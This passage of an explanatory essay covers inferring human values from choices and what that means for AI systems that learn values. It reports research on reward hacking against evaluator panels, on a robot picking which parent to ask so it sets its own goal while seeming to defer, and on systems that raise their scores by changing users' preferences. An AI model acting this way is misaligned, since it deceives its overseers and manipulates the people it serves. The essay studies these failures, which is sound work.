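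But ordinary shuffling can miss slow changes. Suppose Maya gets tired and takes the quick $20 more often toward the end, when most of the six-month questions happen to come. Her real answers would then fit better than the shuffled ones even if the delay didn't matter to her.

Brain researchers have run into this problem. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) argued that some neurons only appeared to represent the values of actions, because even weak correlations over time in their activity could produce a false match. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a reply to this criticism, describes a stricter test that compares neural activity with behavior from other sessions, which has similar slow changes but no real connection to that activity. To test Maya's answers in the same way, a researcher could keep them in order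 and pair them with the question order from another session. Passing this test would show that her answers depend on the questions, but it wouldn't favor discounting over overlooking as the explanation.

### Simulating people with known values

A researcher can't observe Maya's true impatience, but can simulate people whose impatience is known and check whether the learner recovers it. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, call this parameter recovery. They simulated players who chose 1,000 times between two slot machines that paid out 20% and 80% of the time. Each player had a learning rate, which determined how much each result changed their estimate of a machine, and a setting for how reliably they chose the machine they rated higher. Fitting the model to the simulated choices recovered both fairly well, except when players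 were extremely reliable or erratic.

In another simulation, the players also favored the machine on one side. Leaving this bias out of the model made the estimates of the other two settings much worse. If a learner's model omits a habit, its estimates of other things may therefore include part of that habit's effect.

Recovery also depends on which questions are asked. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* (Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis, 2023) tested 11 models of choices between sooner and later rewards. With one set of questions, the correlations between the true and recovered settings of the two simplest models were only 0.33 to 0.51. With 380 questions covering many amounts and delays, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.98.

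A related check, model recovery, tests whether researchers can tell which model produced the data. They simulate choices from every model, fit all the models to each simulated dataset, and count how often the model that produced the data fits best. Wilson and Collins did this with five models of slot-machine players. When choices were noisy, the most complex model fit best on only 30% of the datasets it had produced, but when it did fit best, it had produced the data 97% of the time. The random-choice model always fit best on its own data, but it had produced only 54% of the datasets it fit best, because noisy choices from other models can also look random.

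Model recovery would expose the problem with Maya's questions, because the discounting model would nearly always win by 2 bits, even when the simulated person was overlooking options.

Wilson and Collins warn that successful recovery is a best case, since real minds are probably more complicated than any of the models, and a comparison ranks only the models it includes. They therefore recommend running the winning model by itself to see whether it behaves like the people it describes. In an example they take from Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, a model that only repeated earlier choices fitted a simulated learner better than its rival did, but it could not switch when the better option changed.

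### Changing the learner

The experiment with Gemma and Llama changed the learner but kept the training comparisons fixed. Researchers can do the same with much simpler models.

Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 now and $150 in a year. An exponential model assumes that delayed money loses the same share of its value each year, so she would need $337.50 to wait three years. A hyperbolic model assumes that this share shrinks over time, so she would need only $250. Under both models she wants $50 extra to wait one year, so that finding doesn't depend on which of the two learners is used. The models give different predictions about whether she would take $300 in three years over $100 now, and asking her would show which prediction is right.

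Even if a model predicts people's choices well, many others may do so too. In one of the experiments that Ballard and colleagues analyzed, ten of the 11 models fitted people's choices very closely. Changing the learner also can't reveal an assumption that the learners share, such as the assumption in both three-year models that she notices the later offer.

### Testing the same people in new situations

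If a learned quantity belongs to a person, it should help predict what she does elsewhere. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, had 291 people aged 8 to 30 complete three learning tasks in one session:

- matching butterflies to their favorite flowers, with feedback that was sometimes misleading
- finding a gold coin in one of two boxes, where the right box switched without warning and was sometimes empty
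- matching pictures to buttons, with accurate feedback but up to five pictures to remember

The researchers fitted the best model for each task and compared each person's settings across tasks. The average learning rate after a good result was 0.22 in the butterfly task, 0.77 in the box task and 0.07 in the button task. The learning rate after a bad result changed with age in opposite directions in the box and button tasks. The amount of noise in people's choices was more consistent across tasks, but only between the butterfly task and each of the others.

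Poor estimates could have caused these mismatches, so Eckstein and colleagues simulated people with identical settings in all three tasks and analyzed them the same way. The analysis detected the shared settings. Real people's settings mostly matched less well across tasks than the simulated people's, so estimation error didn't fully explain the mismatches.

The differences often made sense. Learning quickly helps when the right box keeps switching, and an empty box is weak evidence when even the right one is empty a quarter of the time. An estimate that depends on the task can still measure something real about the person's behavior. So Eckstein and colleagues give good reason to doubt that people have one fixed learning rate, but not to conclude that each estimate is an artifact, since the tasks, data and models all changed together.

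*The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (Pike, Board and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 548 people and five other tasks. Recovery was excellent for most settings, and most were at least fairly stable when 115 people repeated the tasks two weeks later. But settings meant to measure the same thing were mostly unrelated across tasks. The strongest correlation, between two measures of how consistently people chose the better option, was 0.23, or about 0.35 after allowing for measurement noise. Only two tasks had learning rates to compare, and one of those tasks gave unreliable results.

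Stability on a single task can be misleading, because a repeatable number may describe only how someone answers one kind of question. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* reports a reliability of 0.93 out of 1 for people's discount rates when they repeated the same task. But when Ballard and colleagues compared each person's results across three sets of questions about delayed money, only 5 to 9 of the 37 settings in their models were credibly correlated between any two sets.

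Simple descriptions of behavior sometimes carry over between tasks better than inferred model parameters do. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* found mostly weak correlations across three tasks between the parameters for a given exploration strategy, and some were negative. How often people switched options correlated across tasks at 0.36 to 0.49.

### Asking questions that separate the accounts

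New questions can distinguish between the two accounts of Maya if the accounts predict different answers. Suppose the discounting model values an amount x due in t months at x / (1 + 0.178t) dollars. The chance that she waits is then σ(0.253 × (value − 20)), where σ is the logistic function. In the overlooking model, she notices an offer due in one month 80% of the time and one due in six months 20% of the time, and takes any larger offer she notices. The table shows the chance that she waits under each model.

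| Question | Discounting | Overlooking |
|---|---|---|
| $20 now or $30 in six months | 20% | 20% |
| $20 now or $60 in six months | 91% | 20% |
| $20 now or $21 in one month | 37% | 80% |
| $20 now or $30 in six months, after she repeats both offers aloud | 20% | Nearly 100% |

Ten questions like the one about $60 should favor the correct account by about 17 bits or more, or over 100,000 to 1, while the original 200 questions favored one account by only 2 bits. Researchers can automate the search for questions like the $60 one with Bayesian optimal experimental design, which *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2024) describes as a way to find experiments that should produce informative data.

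A defender of the overlooking account could reply that Maya is more likely to notice an offer when the sum is large. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) proves that choices can reveal both what people prefer and which options they consider, but only under assumptions about how the two are related and which features of the options vary. The simplest such assumption for Maya would be that the amount of money affects how much she likes an offer but not whether she notices it.

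Having her repeat the offers tests her attention more directly. If she then waits for the $30, that is evidence against the discounting account. But she might wait because she took the exercise as a hint to do so, so the researcher should include some offers where the later sum is smaller. If she starts waiting six months for $15, the exercise is affecting more than her attention.

*Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) analyzed an experiment that varied how much effort it took to pay attention. The results were consistent with people's preferences staying the same while the options they considered changed.

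Even a change in wording can help test whether a learned value is an artifact. *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* reports that people are more willing to wait for "$150 in one year" when the alternative is "$100 today and $0 in one year" instead of just "$100 today". The extra zero changes no payment, so ordinary discounting can't explain the effect. Overlooking could, but the paper attributes the effect to how people seem to weigh the difference in money against the difference in time. Neither of Maya's learners included this third explanation.

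Another intervention is to remove the delay. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, found that the hyperbolic pattern of strong impatience over short delays appeared almost unchanged in tasks with similar calculations but no waiting. This suggests that the pattern comes at least partly from the difficulty of the calculation rather than a dislike of waiting.

However, such tasks can confuse people. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argued that the main result of a related study, Oprea's *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity*, was driven by the 75% of participants who got comprehension questions wrong. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the result still held among the other 25% when measured by the average instead of the median. An intervention therefore needs a check that participants understood what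 had changed.

### Where further choices can't help

Suppose Maya usually waits for the $60, and repeating the offers makes no difference. Discounting then explains her choices better than overlooking does, but it still isn't clear that she cares less about her future.

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that perfectly patient people could behave as if they discounted the future because they foresee it imperfectly. Such people combine a noisy estimate of a future reward with a prior expectation, which pulls the estimate toward what they would normally expect. Some versions of this idea are testable. Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, found signs of it in how randomly people choose and in their greater patience when the sums are larger.

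But a bias could also match discounting exactly. Suppose that whenever Maya imagines getting $30 in six months, it seems like $14.50 today, however the question is worded and however often someone reminds her. If every other delayed sum shrinks in her imagination by exactly the discount in the first model, she will answer every question the same way as someone who sees the future clearly and cares less about it. One account puts the discount formula in the reward function, and the other puts the same formula in the planner.

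The right advice still depends on which account is true. If Maya cares less about later money, locking her savings away would frustrate her, but if she only misjudges how much that money will matter to her, she might be grateful. As with Leo, relying on her own answer would require a normative assumption.

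## What follows for building systems that learn human values?

The choice between the two accounts of Maya matters even more if a system acting for her can create situations she has never experienced. Two models of a person's values can give the same results for everything in her past but different ones for options that only a powerful system could bring about.

### Where two value models part ways

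Suppose an assistant plans Priya's weeks. In the weeks on record, she spent one to five hours with friends and gave higher ratings to the weeks when she spent more time with them. Two models fit her ratings about equally well. In model A, each hour is worth 10 points. In model B, company also tires her, so x hours are worth 12x − 0.4x² points.

| Hours with friends | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
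| 1 | 10 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 30 | 32.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 15 | 150 | 90 |
| 60 | 600 | −720 |

For weeks like those on record, the two scores differ by at most 2.5 points, and both models rank the weeks in the same order. An assistant limited to such weeks will recommend five hours whichever model it uses. But if it can fill her whole calendar and uses model A, it will choose 60 hours, the week with the worst score in the table under model B.

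Searching for a high score makes such gaps more likely to matter, because the search favors options that the model overrates. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a traffic-control example. In normal driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed looks like a good proxy for what commuters want. But a policy optimized for speed did worse by the true standard than ordinary human driving.

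### Stating the assumptions openly

Behavior alone can't supply the normative assumptions a learner needs, so designers can write theirs down and defend them. In Priya's case, they might assume that feeling exhausted on Monday is evidence that she saw too many people at the weekend. Anyone who disagreed could rerun the learner without that assumption and see which recommendations changed.

The best argument for stating value assumptions openly is that designers make them anyway. Teams that pool raters' comparisons often end up using something close to a voting rule called the Borda count, even if they didn't mean to choose one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. If most say yes, counting their answers equally may be a fair way to measure enjoyment. But it is a poor way to decide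 whether the copying is acceptable, because the copyright holders may deserve a veto. If developers say which question they are answering, the copyright holders can at least object.

But a written assumption can still be wrong, and nobody knows how many assumptions a learner needs. This approach doesn't require values to be independent of the observer, because the designers can defend their assumptions as a choice without claiming to have discovered what Priya really wants.

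### Acting on several models at once

The assistant could also keep both models of Priya and combine them. If it averages their scores, it will choose 27.5 hours with friends, which model B rates below her usual five. The average also depends on the scale of each model's scores, which is arbitrary. Doubling all of model A's scores leaves its rankings unchanged but changes the assistant's choice to 40 hours.

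A more cautious assistant could judge each week by the lower of its two scores. It would then choose 15 hours, which is better than five under both models. This rule is appealing because the assistant doesn't need to know which model is right.

But adding models can make the cautious rule useless. Suppose model C matches model A up to five hours but subtracts 10 points for every hour after that. It fits the record as well as model A does, but it rates any change from five hours as worse, so the assistant would keep Priya at five hours indefinitely. For almost any new plan, some model that fits her past will rate the plan as worse, so designers have to decide which models to include, and that decision is another normative assumption.

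For a related problem, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, worked out exactly how safety trades off against paralysis. Several generative models can answer the same request, and some may be unsafe, but nobody knows which. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and checks how likely every model was to give that answer. With three models, of which it assumes two are safe, it accepts the answer with this probability:

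chance of accepting = average of the two lowest probabilities / average of all three

If the models have a 10%, 9% and 8% chance of giving the answer, the algorithm accepts it 94% of the time. If the chances are 10%, 0.1% and 0.1%, the algorithm accepts it 3% of the time. After rejecting R answers in a row, it gives no answer.

The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the two safest models. The chance of no answer is (1 − Z)^R, where Z measures how much the models' likely answers overlap. Suppose Z is 0.1 and the two safest models average one unsafe answer in a million. With R at 10, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most one in 100,000, but the algorithm gives no answer 35% of the time. Raising R to 50 reduces the chance of no answer to 0.5% but raises the limit on unsafe answers to one in 20,000. Kalai and colleagues warn that the likely answers of even harmless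 language models may overlap very little. If Z were 0.001, the algorithm would give no answer 95% of the time even with R at 50.

### Errors that every model shares

A panel of value models, like an ensemble of reward models, can't correct a mistake that all its members make. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that such a mistake also can't be detected from the panel's scores alone. If every model overrates an answer by five points, the scores are the same as if the answer were five points better. If the shared and individual errors are independent and each has a variance of 1, the error in the panel's average score has a variance of 2 with one model, 1.2 with five, and never less than 1.

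Searching through more options makes the remaining error worse. If v is the variance of the average's error and very large errors are rare enough, the expected error of the highest-scoring of K options is at most √(2v ln K), apart from any constant that affects all the options equally. For the panel of five, this limit rises slowly, from about 2.4 with 10 options to 4.1 with 1,000. The condition about large errors matters in cases like Priya's, where the two models differ by at most 2.5 points on ordinary weeks but by 1,320 on the 60-hour week.

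Afrin and Shihab also tested panels on school math problems, where anyone can check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five judges chose the one with the highest average score. The chosen answer was correct for 10% of the test problems, although the 32 answers included a correct one for about 37%. Panels of five still did better than single judges by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Using the lowest score instead of the average made no clear difference, so the cautious rule that helped Priya may not help much in practice.

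Training against a panel can cause a worse failure. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve math problems using rewards from several evaluators. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell while its rewards kept rising, apparently because it had found wrong answers that all the evaluators rewarded. Kohli's nine judges also shared errors. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

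A panel can be useful even if none of its models describes Priya's true values, so this approach doesn't require values to be observer-independent. But the models must make different mistakes about the options where a mistake would be serious.

### Asking when the models disagree

When its models disagree, the assistant could ask Priya instead of doing nothing. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied a program that can consult a mentor and must avoid irreversible mistakes. In general, the program either has to ask constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if a program could learn the mentor's way of deciding in a setting without such dangers, both its rate of asking and its losses can approach zero over time.

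*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a rule for when a program should ask for help. The program works out what it would normally do, then compares the current situation with earlier ones that called for the same action. If one is similar enough, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks. Priya's assistant might schedule six hours without asking but check with her before scheduling 60. If its standard of similarity is too strict, it will ask her about every small change, and if the standard is too loose, it may not ask when it should.

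A program can also become cautious by planning for the worst among many possible models of the world. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves that a sufficiently pessimistic program probably won't cause an event that has never happened before, and that it asks a mentor questions less often over time. This caution could prevent a disaster, but it could also prevent a good event that has no precedent, such as the first cure for a disease.

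Another weakness is that a system may be able to choose whom it asks. In an example from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), a robot has to find out whether a child should become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money earns 10 points if the answer is banker, fetching a stethoscope earns 1 point if the answer is doctor, and each step loses 0.1 points. If the robot expects the mother to say banker and the father to say doctor, it scores higher by asking the mother, even if she is further away. By doing so, it chooses its own goal while appearing to defer to the family.

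Asking a mentor doesn't require an observer-independent value, because designers can decide that the mentor's answer counts. They still have to choose the mentor and stop the system from asking around until it gets a favorable answer.

### People's reasons and the links between values

People's reasons can distinguish between models when their choices can't. If Priya says she left a party early because she was tired, that supports model B, while leaving to meet another friend would fit model A. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho, 2026) analyzed open-ended answers from PRISM, a dataset about what people want from AI. Nearly everyone seemed to value truthfulness, but they defined it in conflicting ways. For instance, one person might want only well-established facts and another might want blunt opinions, a difference that a choice between two answers can hide.

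*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers going further and inferring what people would want if they were better informed or thought harder. This works best when someone's wants rest on a mistake. It is less helpful when her values themselves change, for example because she takes up an art form to learn to love it. Her new values aren't better informed than her old ones, so an assistant can't decide which to follow by adding more information. Reflection gives an observer-independent answer only if she would reach the same conclusion however the conversation went.

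Another source of evidence is how a person's values fit together. People have opinions about far more things than they ever get to choose between, and de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls predicting the rest the value generalization problem. He has never met the French president's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and safety, which nearly everyone values. On his account, the value of an outcome o is:

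V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome is the difference o makes, in her view, to the expected value of that outcome. Suppose Miriam scores having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 30% to 10%. If she doesn't care about the vaccine for its own sake, it is worth −10 − (−30) = 20 points to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. A learner that inferred from her vaccination that she likes vaccinations would have predicted that choice perfectly, but it might recommend the vaccine even if she were immune.

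The most attractive feature of this proposal is that it covers events nobody has experienced. A system that has learned that people value their lives and families can infer that they would oppose an unprecedented catastrophe, without data on how anyone responded to one. Many models of human values should predict this opposition, even if their predictions about Priya's weekends differ.

De Font-Reaulx supports the proposal with examples and findings from neuroscience, but doesn't test it in a working system. He leaves open what a system should do about false beliefs, such as a smoker's belief that cigarettes are harmless. The links between values also don't rule out a reversed account like the earlier one of Leo, because the formula still holds if every sign changes. The proposal relies on observer-independence more than the others do, because de Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological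 facts and needs the links between them to be facts too.

### Giving up the search for true values

Several concepts could deserve the name "human values", but Steiner goes further in *Reducing Goodhart* and denies that a person has one set of true values for a learner to find. Steiner therefore recasts Goodhart's law as different models of a person drifting away from each other, rather than a proxy drifting away from the person's true values. Priya's table fits this version because it shows two models diverging and includes no true values to compare them with.

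Steiner would choose between models by asking how people want to be modeled. Priya might accept a model that treats her tiredness as a reason to stay home and reject one that explains her friendships as a search for status, even if both predict her behavior equally well. *Goodhart*, the closing essay in the series, adds that a system should avoid situations where the models stop agreeing. Steiner thinks it is a mistake to imagine a hidden paradise in those situations, because describing people as having preferences no longer makes much sense there.

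The best argument for this approach is that engineers can carry out the comparisons it needs. They can compare a model with other models and with what people say about being modeled, but they have no access to true values to compare it with. The approach doesn't need values to be observer-independent, because it begins by denying that there is a unique set of values to find.

Its main weakness is circularity, which Steiner acknowledges and accepts. To infer how Priya wants to be modeled, a system must start with some model of her. Two systems that started with different models might end up with different standards and each conclude that she approves of its own. Steiner also lists unsolved problems, including how a system could compare preferences across models that describe the world in different terms. One reader objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs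 from the past, especially if AI systems invent new technologies. Staying where the models agree may then be impossible.

Testing for artifacts may also be hard in practice. In *The AI is the model*, Steiner argues that values can't be separated neatly from the system that models them. Wanting to go to the gym, for example, makes sense only in a description of the world that includes gyms, people and trips. So there may be no compact list of values for engineers to extract and inspect, in which case they would have to test the behavior of the whole system.

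### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning general-purpose assistants with the ideal of a good assistant instead. Such an assistant learns what a user wants but doesn't treat that as its final goal. It admits when it is unsure and refuses to help her harm others. When she can't rank her options, it helps her choose without steering her toward one. People affected by AI systems would negotiate norms for each role, so a self-driving car would follow different norms from a writing assistant.

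The proposal is close to what developers already do. Raters who compare chatbot answers usually follow instructions for judging helpfulness or harmlessness rather than their personal preferences, so their judgments are evidence about norms for an assistant. Agreeing on a limited set of norms should also be easier than agreeing on a ranking of every possible outcome.

People may still fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use the norms people would accept if they bargained, and that groups could often run separate systems when neither system harms outsiders. The first proposal brings back the original problem, because different learners might predict different bargains. Agreement on a norm's wording may not be enough either, since Sepúlveda Coelho's results suggest that people could all accept a norm of truthfulness and then disagree about which answers break it.

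This approach can work even if Priya's private values depend on the observer, but the norms must be public enough for different people and machines to recognize when an assistant has broken them.

### When the system changes the person

Suppose the assistant fills Priya's weeks with company because it uses model A. After a year she might have become more sociable, and model A would then fit her better than model B. Her new preference would be a real pattern by Dennett's test, and any observer could find it, but it wouldn't exist if the assistant had used model B.

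*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how a system can score higher by changing people's preferences. In its example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he scores the first one a system shows him at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at 100, which brings the total after three to 100. A system that maximizes the sum of these scores will therefore convert him if it has more than two rounds. Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences prevents that, but if he starts out as a believer, the system will show him conspiracy theories forever.

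Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either encouraged questionable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One objective accepts a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could have. Doing nothing always passes that test, and often few other plans do. The mathematics also can't distinguish good influence from bad, because Bob's numbers could also describe a reluctant child who comes to love reading.

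Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that systems can't avoid influencing people, so designers should set limits on how they do it. They propose that a system should:

- avoid deepening conflicts between someone's short-term wants and longer-term commitments
- lead to results that she endorses at the end
- limit how far and how fast it changes her preferences
- avoid worsening factual errors that affect what she wants
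- keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants

No single limit is enough. For example, Bob the believer might endorse his conversion, but the limit on factual errors would rule it out. Kanwal and Tran don't say how strict the limits should be. They also admit that comparing a person with how she would have developed without the system is a poor guide if she was heading toward addiction.

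Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built on this proposal with a mathematical model of people whose assistants pull them toward a record of their past values. When social conditions change at a steady rate, a person's values lag behind by:

lag in time steps = (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its record, and w is how quickly the person adapts to her surroundings. With λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05, the lag is 20 steps without any pull, 40 if α is 0.1, and 120 if α is 0.5. If α is 0.1, raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag from 40 steps to 24. In simulations of sudden change, people with strongly pulling assistants stayed poorly adapted to their surroundings for much longer but kept using the assistants, because each one still matched its user.

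These results support updating a learned model of someone's values often, but they depend heavily on the study's assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues measure well-being by how closely people's values fit current conditions, so in their model, values that lag behind those conditions can only hurt people. They acknowledge that resisting social change can sometimes be morally necessary. They also simulated the people, so the results don't show how strongly real assistants influence their users.

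Limiting influence requires measuring how far a person's values have moved, so observer-independence matters to constructive alignment. Two learners with different models of Priya could disagree about whether an assistant had changed her too much. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what someone would choose in the same situation with and without the system's influence. Observers could agree more easily about a change in Priya's choices than about a change in her values, but they would still have to work out whether what she wanted had changed or only what she believed.
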